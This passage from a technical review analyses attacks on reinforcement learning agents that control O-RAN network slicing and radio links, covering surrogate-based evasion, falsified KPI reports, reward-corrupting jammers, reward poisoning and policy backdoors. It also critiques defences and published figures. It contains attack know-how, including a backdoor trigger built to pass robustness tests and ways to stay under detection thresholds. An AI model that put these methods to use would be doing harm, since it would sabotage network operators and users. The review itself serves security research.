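Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, tested an attacker with more realistic access. A malicious app on the same RIC observes another app's inputs and decisions, trains a surrogate model to imitate that app, and then writes false values to the shared database. The victims were a classifier that detects radio interference and another that decides when to switch cells off to save power. Neither was a reinforcement learning agent.

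Calculating even a single-step FGSM perturbation took 1.4 seconds on one surrogate and 4 seconds on another, too slow for a near-real-time xApp, which acts within a second. With the slower surrogate, the attack missed 87.5% of the inputs. A universal perturbation solved this problem because it is a single pattern, calculated in advance, that can be added to any input.

The universal pattern was faster to apply but needed larger changes. The pattern from the best surrogate left the interference classifier about 99% accurate with a limit of 0.05 but reduced its accuracy to 37% with a limit of 0.5. On a laboratory LTE/5G network, an attack of this kind made the xApp miss a jammer, and the base station then failed to adapt its transmissions to the interference. Adversarial training forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not stop the attack.

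The same approach could in principle work against a slicing agent, since a malicious xApp could also record the agent's states and actions. Speed might matter less there, because a policy that reads a short list of KPIs needs a much smaller neural network than the image classifiers used as surrogates. But Gajjar and colleagues' results do not show how well a copied policy would work or how much harm a series of wrong allocations would cause.

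### Checking reports against the rest of the network

When several operators share a network, one may have a financial reason to report false measurements. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue Cell*, assume that operators earn money for each phone their cells serve, so a malicious operator falsifies its cell's KPIs to attract more phones.

The attack targets a model that forecasts the service quality each cell would offer, and a traffic steering xApp that uses the forecasts to decide whether to move a phone. Neither is a reinforcement learning agent. The attacker trained a substitute for the forecasting model and used it to find false KPIs that would make its own cell look better. In a simulation with six cells and 50 phones, the average number of users on the attacker's cell rose from 4.27 to 10.61, an increase of 148.5%. The paper reports 248.5% more users, but that figure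 is the new average as a percentage of the old one. One neighbouring cell lost 43% of its users.

The study's detector should be relevant to reinforcement learning too, because it examines only the reports, not the model that uses them. For each cell, a neural network called an autoencoder compresses recent KPIs into a short summary. A second autoencoder takes that summary and the average summary of the other cells, and reconstructs the original report. Both are trained only on genuine data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the report does not fit the cell's usual behaviour or the state of the network around it.

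The detector was 99.2% accurate and caught every malicious report in the test. Its precision was 95.8%, so about one alarm in 24 was false. A simpler detector, an isolation forest, also caught every attack, but nearly half its alarms were false.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real network. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of honest reports, and that about 18% of the test reports were malicious. If only one report in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rate would produce about ten false alarms for every malicious report. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row before raising an alarm could eliminate false alarms in the test, but this delays the response and can miss attacks. The test also did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and chose false KPIs that it would accept.

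### What "KPI poisoning" can mean

Several of these studies use the word "poisoning" for changes to live measurements. Aizikovich and colleagues, in their overview of earlier work, list as poisoning an attack that feeds false KPIs to a running slicing xApp, and cite a paper called *KPI Poisoning* on attacks against the near-real-time control loop. Gajjar and colleagues describe their attack as "data poisoning via inference data access", although it does not alter the victim's training.

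Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether the damage outlasts the attack. That depends on whether the agent later learns from the false KPIs.

### Why robustness does not rule out a backdoor

State perturbation and a backdoor can look identical from outside, because in both cases an attacker changes a live KPI report and the agent makes a bad decision. A universal perturbation is even more like a backdoor trigger, since it is a fixed pattern that works on many inputs. But a planted trigger needs no gradients or surrogate model at run time, because the attacker has already trained the policy to respond to it.

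It might seem that a policy which ignores small false changes must also be safe from triggers. But a robustness test checks only the neighbourhood of the states it starts from. A policy passes if

$$\pi(s') = \pi(s) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|s'-s\|_\infty \le \Delta$$

for every tested state $s$. A trigger can lie far outside all of these neighbourhoods.

Suppose the example policy also reads a fourth KPI, $m$, which stays between 0 and 0.2 in normal operation. A malicious vendor trains a backdoor that changes the margin to

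$$D_{\text{backdoor}} = D - 5\max(0,\; m - 0.8).$$

A single unit in a neural network can produce the extra term. A robustness test with a limit of 0.05 never raises $m$ above 0.25, so the extra term stays at zero and the backdoored policy gets the same result as the clean one. A gradient-based search would not find the backdoor either, because the extra term's gradient with respect to $m$ is zero in that range. When the attacker later sets $m$ to 0.9, the margin falls from 0.12 to −0.38 and the agent gives the slice 3 PRBs.

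In this example, the operator would have to raise the limit above 0.6 for the test to reach the trigger. A policy that passed the test at that limit would be useless as an allocator, because it would take the same action whether its buffer was nearly empty or nearly full. The operator could allow large changes to $m$ alone, but would first have to suspect that this KPI carried the trigger.

If a policy keeps its choice throughout a neighbourhood, no backdoor trigger within that neighbourhood can change it. But an attacker who can write any value to the database can use a larger trigger. A test with PGD is also weaker than a proof, since it shows only that one search found no harmful change. Robust training by the vendor does not rule out a backdoor either, because a dishonest vendor could make a policy resistant to jamming and still plant a backdoor in it.

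## Jamming that corrupts the reward of a network slicing agent

A radio jammer can poison an agent's reward while the agent is still learning, even without access to the base station, because each request it blocks makes a good allocation look worthless. But in the only study with figures that show whether the damage lasts, nearly all the lost reward was lost during the jamming, and the policy showed little damage afterwards.

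Jamming is a weaker way to poison a reward than editing it directly, because a jammer can make a request fail but cannot choose the reward the agent receives. In the earlier example, where 30 PRBs earned 1.0 and 3 PRBs earned 0.1, an attacker who edited the reward had to subtract 1.5 more than 60% of the time to reverse the agent's preference. A jammer that blocks a share $p$ of the 30-PRB allocations only lowers their average reward to $1-p$, so it has to block more than 90% of them while leaving the 3-PRB allocations alone. Even if it blocks all of them, the learned value settles at 0, compared with −0.5 under direct editing. Two clean trials are then enough to restore the correct preference, compared with five after direct editing.

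### A jammer that learns from failure notices

Shi and colleagues attack a Q-learning agent based on the design in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Resource Optimization in 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek, 2020). The agent decides which requests to grant. Each request has a priority weight between 1 and 5, occupies its resource blocks for up to 10 time slots once granted, and expires if it isn't granted within its waiting limit of at most 20 slots. Learning helps because each grant ties up blocks that later, perhaps more valuable requests could use.

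An outside attacker cannot falsify the agent's state, because the base station tracks it itself. The attacker also cannot build an exact copy of the agent, because the requests and their weights are not visible over the air.

The jammer therefore trains a different agent, also with Q-learning. Its state is the set of blocks that the jammer senses as free, since the base station is likely to assign those next. Its action is to jam some of them, up to a fixed budget, or to stay silent. With 11 free blocks and a budget of five, it has 462 possible combinations, plus silence. Its reward is the number of requests that fail because of the jamming.

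The jammer counts failures by listening on jammed blocks for negative acknowledgments (NACKs), the messages that phones send when a transmission fails. It can detect a NACK without decoding it because a NACK is shorter than a data transmission and follows it after a fixed delay.

The researchers simulated 30 phones and a base station with 11 blocks. The jammer ran for 10,000 slots of 0.23 ms each, or 2.3 seconds. They compared it with a random jammer and with a "myopic" one, which tries to cause as much harm as possible in the current slot and ignores the future. Without an attack, the base station received an average reward of 3.032 per slot. The table shows the largest drop in this average, measured after the jamming stopped, and the number of slots the average took to return to 3.032.

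| Blocks jammed | Learned: drop | Learned: recovery | Myopic: drop | Myopic: recovery | Random: drop | Random: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1,038 | 1.343 | 1,035 | 1.000 | 1,197 |
| 2 | 1.801 | 1,191 | 1.587 | 1,060 | 1.489 | 1,233 |
| 3 | 1.957 | 1,548 | 1.684 | 1,028 | 1.813 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 2.014 | 2,086 | 1.775 | 1,207 | 2.061 | 1,180 |
| 5 | 2.714 | 2,038 | 1.772 | 1,365 | 2.273 | 1,202 |

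With five jammed blocks, the learned attack removed about 90% of the reward. Shi and colleagues report that it lengthened recovery by up to 77%, deepened the largest drop by up to 53% and increased the total loss by up to 59%. Each figure is the increase over the weaker of the two alternatives, at the budget where the gap was widest. Compared with random jamming at a budget of five, the increases are 70%, 19% and 24%.

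At smaller budgets the learned attack's advantage is less clear. Random jamming caused a slightly larger drop with four blocks, and the agent took longer to recover from it with one or two. The random jamming results are averages over 20 runs, but the paper mentions no repeated runs for the learned attack, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The myopic jammer was the least effective at the higher budgets because it was predictable. The base station's agent learned the jammer's pattern, and the agent's reward kept rising during the attack. Learning during an attack can therefore help the agent as well as harm it.

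### How much damage outlasts the jamming

The clearest sign of a corrupted policy appeared late in the attack. Under the learned jammer, the reward fell quickly, stayed roughly level, and then fell again from about slot 9,000. Shi and colleagues attribute the second fall to the agent, which had started to choose the wrong requests. In a smaller system with five blocks, the second fall began at about slot 3,200. The jammer therefore had to run for 2.1 seconds in the larger system and 0.7 seconds in the smaller one before the learned errors became visible. If an xApp made a decision every 10 ms and learned at the same pace per decision, the jammer would need 90 seconds to reach slot 9,000.

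The recovery times look long partly because of how the researchers measured them. They tracked the average reward over the previous 1,000 slots. When the jamming stops, that average still consists entirely of jammed slots, and the last of these drops out only 1,000 slots later. Even an agent that returned to normal immediately would therefore appear to need about 1,000 slots, or 0.23 seconds, to recover. (A few recovery times in the smaller system are slightly shorter. This is possible because the target of normal performance came from the first 1,000 slots of a run, when the agent was still inexperienced and easier to beat.)

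The averaging also accounts for most of the reported total loss, which adds up the gap between the average and its normal level during recovery. Suppose that the agent recovers immediately and that its losses were spread evenly over the last 1,000 jammed slots. The gap then shrinks in a straight line from its largest value $G$ to zero, and the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{1000} G\left(1-\frac{k}{1000}\right) \approx 500\,G.$$

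In all 15 results for the larger system, the reported total is between 497 and 520 times the largest drop. For the learned attack on five blocks, the formula predicts 1,357, and the reported total is 1,410. The difference of 53 is about the reward the base station receives in 17 or 18 normal slots (about 4 ms in total).

Some lasting damage probably did occur. In the same case, the average stayed below normal for another 1,038 slots after the last jammed slot had dropped out of it. Delayed requests cannot explain this, because they expire within 20 slots. The agent was probably still making occasional mistakes, but they had very little effect.

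Shi and colleagues suggest that recovery time matters partly because an attacker could stop jamming to save energy or avoid detection, then start again before the agent has recovered. But in their own results, the base station earned nearly its full reward during such a pause, which weakens this argument.

### Defences and what they cost

Q-Protect, the simplest of the defences that Shi and colleagues propose, stops updating the agent's table when the average reward drops by 10%. With the same 1,000-slot average and a loss of 2 per slot, the drop would take about 150 slots, or 35 ms, to reach 10%. This delay should matter little, because the learned errors took thousands of slots to appear.

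The researchers argue that an attacker cannot get around Q-Protect because the attacker cannot force the base station to learn. But a jammer that kept the loss just under 10% would never trigger Q-Protect. Q-Protect also prevents useful learning, so the agent could no longer adapt to a predictable jammer. If the reward fell for a reason other than jamming, such as a lasting change in demand, the base station would freeze a policy it should update. The paper does not specify when learning should resume.

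Two other defences make the base station harder to predict. RandomOpt chooses at random among the actions that share the highest estimated value, which does not reduce performance if the estimates are correct. RandomTop also includes actions with at least half that value, which adds more randomness but can reduce performance even without an attack. Neither defence helps against a random jammer, because it does not rely on predicting the base station's actions.

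MisNACK distorts the feedback that the jammer uses to judge its success. If at least one of a phone's blocks is not jammed, the phone sends its failure notice there, where the jammer is not listening. If all its blocks are jammed, it sends several notices so that the jammer overestimates its success. This requires phones to follow a different procedure, and the extra notices use some capacity.

MisNACK works only against a jammer that relies on failure notices from the blocks it has jammed. The jammer in *Robust Network Slicing* (2023) alternates between jamming and listening, and estimates which channels were busy from the signal power on each channel before and after an attack. Hiding the notices would therefore not remove its feedback. The jammer has no information about the users' requests or the victim's reward.

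Shi and colleagues found that every defence shortened recovery when the attacker jammed three or more blocks. With one jammed block, recovery improved little, and with two, both random schemes made it slower than no defence. RandomOpt, RandomTop and a combination of Q-Protect, RandomTop and MisNACK reduced the loss of reward in most cases. They do not credit Q-Protect alone with this reduction, which is consistent with the attack doing little lasting damage, since Q-Protect preserves the policy but does not make the jammer miss.

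In the five-block system with two jammed blocks, the combination reduced the total loss by 23%, from 418 to 321. With one jammed block, however, the total loss rose from 253 to 267 and the largest drop from 0.476 to 0.536, although the researchers describe the combination as an improvement there too.

### Service violations under a fixed jamming budget

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) applies a similar attack to a deep learning agent and measures how often each slice misses the performance that the operator promised in its service level agreement (SLA). The victim is a double deep Q-network, which uses one neural network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, so that it overestimates values less often. In each slot, the agent chooses which slices to serve. The jammer is also a double deep Q-network and learns from NACKs.

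The base station has 11 blocks and the jammer can block five. The slices differ as follows:

| | eMBB | URLLC | mMTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks needed | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of a request in each slot | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Reward for a successful request | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Requests that must succeed | 85% | 95% | 80% |

A slice must meet its success target and a minimum data rate over a sliding window of 20 slots. The agent loses 2 points of reward in every slot for each slice in violation.

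Without an attack, violations were negligible. The jammer learned to target URLLC and mMTC, whose violation rates rose to similarly high levels, while eMBB was hardly affected. The paper plots the rates but does not state their values. Its discussion of recovery contradicts the result for eMBB by describing persistently high violations in all three slices during the attack.

The jammer's choice follows almost directly from the settings. URLLC and mMTC need four blocks in total, so the jammer can either block both or use its whole budget on eMBB. If the base station serves every request, jamming the two smaller slices causes an average of 0.7 failures per slot, compared with 0.6 for eMBB. A jammer that always blocked URLLC and mMTC could do the same damage without learning anything.

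The victim's task is also unusually easy. The three slices need nine blocks in total and the base station has 11, so it can always serve every request, and doing so is the best policy. During the attack, no policy can protect a slice that the jammer blocks in every slot, because the agent chooses which slices to serve but cannot move them to other blocks. Jamming alone would therefore produce high violation rates during the attack, so these rates are weak evidence that the agent has learned anything wrong.

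The same applies to most of the fall in reward. With a perfect policy and no attack, the average reward would be 0.61 per slot. If the jammer blocked URLLC and mMTC completely, the agent would lose the 0.25 that these slices normally contribute and incur 4 points in penalties, reducing its reward to −3.64 even though the policy had made no mistake. The penalties account for 94% of this fall.

The jamming could still have damaged the agent's learned policy. When a slice is jammed continuously, the agent earns the same reward whether or not it serves that slice, so the reward no longer favors serving it. The agent might then skip some of the slice's requests after the attack ends. The base station always has enough resource blocks, so every skipped request would be a clear error and could be counted directly. The paper doesn't report that count, or a comparison with a jammed copy of the agent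 whose policy was frozen.

### What the 20-slot window adds to recovery

Tashman and Cherkaoui observe that after the jamming stops, eMBB recovers fastest and the agent's reward eventually matches that of an agent that was never attacked. They conclude that the attack does no permanent damage to the policy. They call the recovery period "nonnegligible" but do not give its length in the text, and part of it is unavoidable because of the window.

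URLLC makes about eight requests in a typical window, and with fewer than 20, a single failure puts it below its 95% target. Even a perfect policy would therefore remain in violation until the last jammed request left the window, up to 20 slots after the attack. At 2 points per slot, the penalty for those slots alone could reach 40 points.

The window also magnifies small mistakes. If the agent skipped just 5% of URLLC requests after the attack, the chance of at least one failure in any 20-slot window would be

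$$1-(1-0.4\times0.05)^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

The slice would then be in violation about a third of the time, even though the agent served 95% of its requests. Violations lasting more than 20 slots point to mistakes by the agent, which may come from the attack or from ordinary exploration, but the violation rate greatly overstates their frequency.

Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute the slower recovery of URLLC and mMTC partly to stricter targets. This may explain URLLC's recovery, but mMTC has a lower target than eMBB. A simpler explanation, which they also give, is that the jammer mostly avoided eMBB, so eMBB had less to recover from.

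### Jamming an agent that teaches another

Errors caused by false rewards can also spread between agents. *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Salehi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies an "expert" agent that divides radio blocks between eMBB and URLLC, and a "learner" that allocates both radio blocks and computing capacity. The learner adds the expert's value estimates to its own, which roughly halves its training time. If jamming has distorted the expert's estimates, the errors pass to the learner.

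The jammer finds occupied blocks by measuring signal energy, so it does not need failure notices either. It cut eMBB throughput by about 50% and increased URLLC delay by about 60% for both agents. The experiments do not separate the errors that the learner inherited from the other agent from the direct effects of jamming on its own transmissions, so they do not show how much of the harm spread from one agent to the other.

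Salehi and colleagues also tested a version of suspended learning adapted from Q-Protect. It worked reasonably well against a constant jammer but did little against the adaptive one, which kept jamming the blocks in use.

The researchers' own defence uses decoy signals to draw the jammer away. An additional antenna transmits the decoys on unused blocks, which a learning agent chooses so that the jammer mistakes them for occupied ones. The researchers report that this improved throughput by 80% and reduced delay by 70% compared with the undefended attack. That improvement would bring throughput back to about 90% of normal. The delay figure cannot be right as stated, because it would make delay about half its level before the attack, yet the researchers acknowledge that performance under the defence remains below normal. They may mean that the decoys removed 70% of the delay added by the attack.

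The decoys require extra hardware and power, as well as up-to-date information about which blocks the jammer is attacking. They also need unused blocks, which a busy base station may not have. The researchers expect the defence to fail if the jammer becomes good enough at predicting the real allocation.

### When the agent does not learn from the jamming

Jamming cannot poison a frozen policy, but users may still have to wait for normal service while the queues clear. Suppose a slice receives 10 packets per millisecond and the base station can send 11. If jamming cuts the sending rate to eight for one second, 2,000 packets build up. Afterwards, the backlog shrinks by only one packet per millisecond, so it takes two more seconds to clear.

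Delavari and Farooq (2026), in *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing*, address this problem by holding some capacity in reserve. In their simulation, an xApp controls 18 spare PRBs out of 218 and can use them to clear queues or replace jammed blocks. The xApp kept URLLC delay low during attacks and used the reserve more sparingly than a rule that tried to replace every jammed block. However, the reserve makes about 8% of capacity unavailable for ordinary allocation, and the strongest attack they tested removed 20 PRBs, more than the whole reserve.

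The xApp learned under jamming, as did the victim agent in Shi and colleagues' study, but its state includes the share of capacity that is still usable, so it can learn different responses for jammed and normal conditions. The victim agent has no such input and has to combine rewards from both conditions in the same estimates. Adding a reliable measure of jamming to an agent's state might let it keep learning during an attack with less harm to its normal behaviour, but it would also give an attacker another measurement to falsify.

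## Reward poisoning by an attacker inside the training loop

An attacker inside the training loop can set the reward to any value, whereas a jammer can only make requests fail. But subtracting the same amount from every reward achieves little. If the attacker in the earlier example subtracts 1.5 from every reward under high demand, the reward is −0.5 for 30 PRBs and −1.4 for 3 PRBs, so the agent still prefers 30.

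When later rewards count, shifting every reward by the same amount still doesn't change which action the agent prefers, provided the task has no natural end. In such a continuing task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every value, as Naik, Wan and colleagues explain in *Reward Centering* (2024). With $\gamma = 0.99$, subtracting 1.5 from each reward lowers every value by 150 and leaves their order unchanged. In a task that can end, the agent might learn to finish early to avoid further losses. Random timing doesn't help the attacker either, because subtracting 1.5 on a random half of the steps lowers the average reward for every action by 0.75. To change which action the agent prefers, the attacker has to alter rewards differently depending on the state or action.

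Subtracting the same amount from every reward can still slow learning. Naik and colleagues found that standard methods performed much worse when rewards were shifted by a constant, because errors in learning a large common offset can hide small differences between actions. Their remedy is to subtract an estimate of the average reward, which also cancels a uniform attack. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that this remedy improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

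### How much the attacker has to change

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general problem for deep agents. The attacker adds $\Delta_t$ to the reward at step $t$ and wants the agent's best learned policy, $\pi_0$, to perform as badly as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta_1,\ldots,\Delta_T} \mathbb{E}\left[V(\pi_0)\right], \quad |\Delta_t| \le B, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_t \ne 0] \le C.$$

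Here $B$ limits the change at any one step and $C$ the number of altered steps. The experiments also limited the total change per episode. $V$ measures performance with the true reward, since a policy that only receives lower false rewards has not become worse.

The attacker can keep $C$ small by choosing a bad policy and penalising only the actions that depart from it. In the PRB example, once the agent has switched to 3 PRBs under high demand, it tries 30 in only 5% of high-demand decisions, so the attacker rarely has to penalise it.

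Xu and colleagues tested this approach and a related one on eight standard control tasks, altering between 0.5% and 20% of the steps. The attacker saw each state, action and reward but knew nothing about the learning algorithm. Both approaches usually produced poor policies. Adding or subtracting rewards at random times was the least effective attack in most cases, and often left the agent performing about as well as it did without an attack. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to steer an agent towards a policy the attacker has chosen.

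If the limit per step is too low, the attack fails no matter how many steps the attacker alters. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) derives a threshold below which poisoning is infeasible. In the PRB example, the two rewards differ by 0.9. An attacker who lowers the higher reward by $B$ and raises the lower one by $B$ can reverse the agent's preference only if $2B > 0.9$, or $B > 0.45$.

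Some policies are hard to induce even with larger changes. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. They test whether a false reward function can leave the rewards for the attacker's preferred actions unchanged and still give those actions the highest value, by a positive margin, in every state the target policy reaches. If such a function exists, the total change the attacker has to make grows more slowly than the length of training. Otherwise it grows in proportion to that length, even against a learner with no special defence.

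Suppose an agent can transmit at zero, half or full power and models the reward as proportional to power. A straight line is never highest in the middle, so the attacker cannot make half power look best with little tampering. A deep network can also learn curves, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that their result for a linear approximation may not hold for the original task.

### Poisoning when two value estimates disagree

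Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*, propose an attack on a radio transmitter that shares a licensed band. The transmitter may use the band as long as its interference at the licensed receiver stays below a limit. Obstacles block the direct path to its own receiver, so the signal travels via a reconfigurable intelligent surface (RIS), a panel whose elements each shift the phase of the signal they reflect. When the phases line up, the reflections reinforce each other. An SAC agent sets the transmit power and the phases, and its reward is the data rate:

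$$r_t = \log_2(1 + \text{SNR}_t),$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver.

SAC has two critics and learns from the lower of their value estimates, which reduces the risk of overestimating. The attack, called Disagreement-Guided Reward Poisoning, measures how far apart the two estimates are:

$$g_t = |Q_1(s_t,a_t) - Q_2(s_t,a_t)|.$$

The attacker keeps a window of the last 200 gaps. If the current gap is above the window's 75th percentile, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount $\delta$ from the reward with probability $p$. The attack also has a 50-step warm-up, but this has no effect because the window takes 200 steps to fill.

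About a quarter of steps should pass the threshold when the gaps are stable. With $p = 0.5$, the attacker therefore alters

$$0.25 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

of rewards. The share falls while the critics are coming into agreement, because the threshold then reflects older, larger gaps.

A poisoning rate of 12.5% affects most of the agent's updates. The agent learns from batches of 16 past steps, so a batch contains two false rewards on average, and about 88% of batches contain at least one. The replay buffer holds 20,000 steps, so if the attack stopped, the last false reward would stay in the buffer for another 20,000 steps, or 200 seconds for an agent that acts every 10 ms. The experiments do not include a recovery period, so they do not show how long the policy would take to improve.

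Tashman and Cherkaoui argue that the attack is effective because large gaps between the critics' estimates mark the moments when the agent is most uncertain and a false reward has the most influence. But the transmitter's choices do not affect how the radio channels change, so a penalty that depended only on the channels would reduce the reward for every action equally and leave the best action the same. The attack must therefore work mainly through differences between actions under the same channel conditions. Critics tend to disagree most about actions the agent has rarely tried, so the attack may harm the agent by discouraging exploration.

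That effect could weaken as the agent learns. The threshold is relative, so about a quarter of steps still pass it even when the critics nearly agree. If the remaining gaps are mostly noise, the attacker is lowering rewards almost at random, which has little effect on the agent's preferences.

### True data rate or poisoned reward

Tashman and Cherkaoui ran each experiment with ten random seeds and plot the results as curves without giving values in the text. Performance fell as $\delta$ or $p$ increased. Enlarging the surface from 6 to 16 elements raised the data rate substantially without an attack, but by less under attack. The disagreement attack did more damage than either an attack that acted every second step or one that acted when the agent was exploring most.

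The paper does not make clear whether the curves show the true data rate or the reward after the attacker's subtraction. One caption refers to "average reward" and the other two to the average rate, while the text uses both terms. If the curves show the poisoned reward, they would fall even if the attack did no harm to the policy. The expected drop would be

$$0.25 \times p \times \delta,$$

or about 0.19 with $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1.5$. A steady decline as $p$ or $\delta$ increases is therefore weak evidence of damage. The smaller benefit from a larger surface is better evidence, because a uniform accounting loss would lower the curves for both sizes equally.

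The comparison with the periodic attack, which poisons every second step, also favours the disagreement attack under either reading, provided both subtract 1.5. Even if neither attack harmed the policy, the periodic attack would then lower the average poisoned reward by 0.75, four times as much as the disagreement attack. If the disagreement attack's curve is still lower, its policy must be worse. However, the paper does not state how much the periodic attack subtracts, only that its "power" varies randomly.

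The periodic attack is also a weak baseline because its timing does not depend on states or actions. On average, it amounts to the uniform subtraction that leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Subtracting the same amount on a random 12.5% of steps would have shown more directly how much the timing matters. The exploration-based attack acts less often as exploration declines, so it may do less damage simply because it alters fewer rewards.

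### Access to the critics and the claim of stealth

The attacker has to read both critics' outputs at every step. Tashman and Cherkaoui cite Xu and colleagues to justify this access, but the attacker in that work knows nothing about the algorithm or its networks. In O-RAN, the vendor that trains the xApp would have the necessary access, but it could also simply alter the finished policy. A malicious xApp that can only write to the shared database could not carry out the attack as described. Once an SAC policy is trained and frozen, it no longer needs its critics.

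*Navigating the Dual-Use Nature and Security Implications of Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (2025) describes a simpler attack for someone who can write to the training data. The attacker inserts fabricated records that pair a good surface setting with a low reward, which links the false reward to an action without the attacker needing to know anything about the critics.

Tashman and Cherkaoui call their attack stealthy and hard to detect, but they did not test it against a detector. A simple detector should work in their simulation, because the agent's state contains the channels on both sides of the surface and its action contains the power and the phases. Together with the fixed noise level, these values are enough to calculate the true data rate. An operator could recalculate every reward and find each one from which the attacker had subtracted 1.5.

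Real channel measurements contain errors, so the match would be less exact. Still, at high signal quality, subtracting 1.5 is equivalent to reporting an SNR almost three times too low, and this would happen in one step out of eight. The check would have to run outside the training process, where the attacker could not alter its result. It could also work for the slicing xApp of Lacava and colleagues, unless the attacker had also falsified the KPIs used to calculate its reward.

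### Falsifying rewards when the agent does well

In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) test a different attack and a defence on a similar radio link. The hybrid surface amplifies the signal when it has harvested enough energy and otherwise only reflects it. An SAC agent controls the surface's phases and the transmitter's beam, and its reward is the receivers' combined data rate.

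The attacker acts when performance exceeds a threshold $A_T$, and either reverses the reward's sign or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. The threshold lets the attacker penalise only good performance, whereas multiplying every reward by the same positive factor would not change which policy earns the most. For example, if $A_T$ is 1.8 and the factor is 0.5, a policy that earns 2.2 receives 1.1, while one that earns 1.7 keeps its full reward and so looks better.

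This also explains why the agent did better when Tashman and Cherkaoui raised the threshold, since it could earn more before the attacker intervened. They attribute the improvement to less frequent attacks, which fits this explanation.

At a threshold of 1.8, scaling the rewards did more harm than reversing their sign. The researchers suggest that scaling steadily prevents the agent from reinforcing good actions. The threshold may also have limited the sign attack. The researchers describe the threshold in one place as a test of the estimated Q-value and in another as a test of recent average rewards. If the attacker averages the false rewards, reversing a sign can pull the average below the threshold and stop the attack. For example, reversing one of ten rewards of 2.2 lowers their average to 1.76, whereas multiplying all ten by 0.9 lowers it only to 1.98, so the attack continues.

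The attacker in this study knows the environment and the learning algorithm. The researchers mention hijacked feedback links and misbehaving devices as ways to falsify rewards. A misbehaving receiver could plausibly report a false data rate, but it would not normally have access to the agent's value estimates.

### A filter for abnormal rewards

The defence first limits each reward to the range from −2 to 2. It then discards any reward more than $\chi$ standard deviations from the running mean of the rewards it has accepted. The first ten rewards, which the researchers assume are clean, provide the initial mean and standard deviation.

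Tashman and Cherkaoui report that the filter gave a higher and more stable data rate than no defence when the attacker reversed signs. They show the improvement only as a curve, without a percentage, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance the filter recovered. They do not report testing the filter against scaling or on an agent that was not under attack.

Reversed rewards are unusually easy to detect in this system because genuine rewards are never negative, so an operator could find reversed ones by checking their sign. A data rate cannot be negative, and the only penalty in the reward applies when the surface amplifies without enough energy, which its switching rule prevents.

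Scaled rewards are harder to filter. Suppose accepted rewards have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\chi = 2$, the filter accepts rewards from 0.4 to 1.6. It would discard a reward that the attacker changed from 1.0 to −1.0, but would accept one scaled to 0.7. It would also discard an average reward altered by the disagreement attack, since subtracting 1.5 leaves −0.5. If the standard deviation were 0.8, the filter would accept that altered reward. The later study of the disagreement attack cites this defence but does not test it.

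The filter can also discard useful experience. If rewards follow a bell curve, the stricter setting that the researchers discuss, $\chi = 1$, rejects about 32% of genuine rewards and reduces the standard deviation of the rest to 54% of its original value. Because the filter updates its limits from accepted rewards alone, it could become progressively stricter and reject the higher rewards that an improving agent earns. The upper limit of 2 causes a similar problem because the agent cannot distinguish a data rate of 2 from one of 3. The researchers report that the stricter setting did not penalise normal learning, but they base this on a single sign-reversal attack.

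Tashman and Cherkaoui also rate their defence as less resource-intensive and easier to use than four others, but they did not run any of the four. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they cite under a different title, is one of these. It considers an attacker who poisons the reward function before an agent learns offline. This setting is closer to O-RAN's offline-training rule than either of Tashman and Cherkaoui's simulations, in which the agent learns while it controls a cognitive radio link and no xApp is involved.

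## How a backdoor is trained into a policy

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the policy to take a chosen action whenever the trigger is present, and to perform as well as a clean policy when it is absent. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write these aims as two optimisation problems. Let $\tau(s)$ be the state $s$ with the trigger inserted, $a^+$ the attacker's target action, $\pi$ a policy from clean training and $\pi^\dagger$ the backdoored policy:

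$$\text{success: } \max\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi^\dagger(a^+ \mid \tau(s))\right], \qquad \text{stealth: } \min\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\,\left|V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right].$$

The first quantity is the attack success rate, written as an average probability. In the second, $V$ is the total discounted reward a policy earns from state $s$ in the unaltered task. A backdoored slicing agent can therefore choose different allocations from a clean agent and still be stealthy, as long as its allocations earn the same reward. Uddin and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires the same choices.

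*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adds that a clean policy should perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise the trigger might exploit a weakness that any policy for the task would have, as state perturbation does. An operator could therefore check whether a suspicious KPI pattern that disrupts a vendor's xApp also disrupts one the operator trained itself. If it doesn't, a backdoor becomes the more likely explanation.

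### Why an agent is harder to backdoor than a classifier

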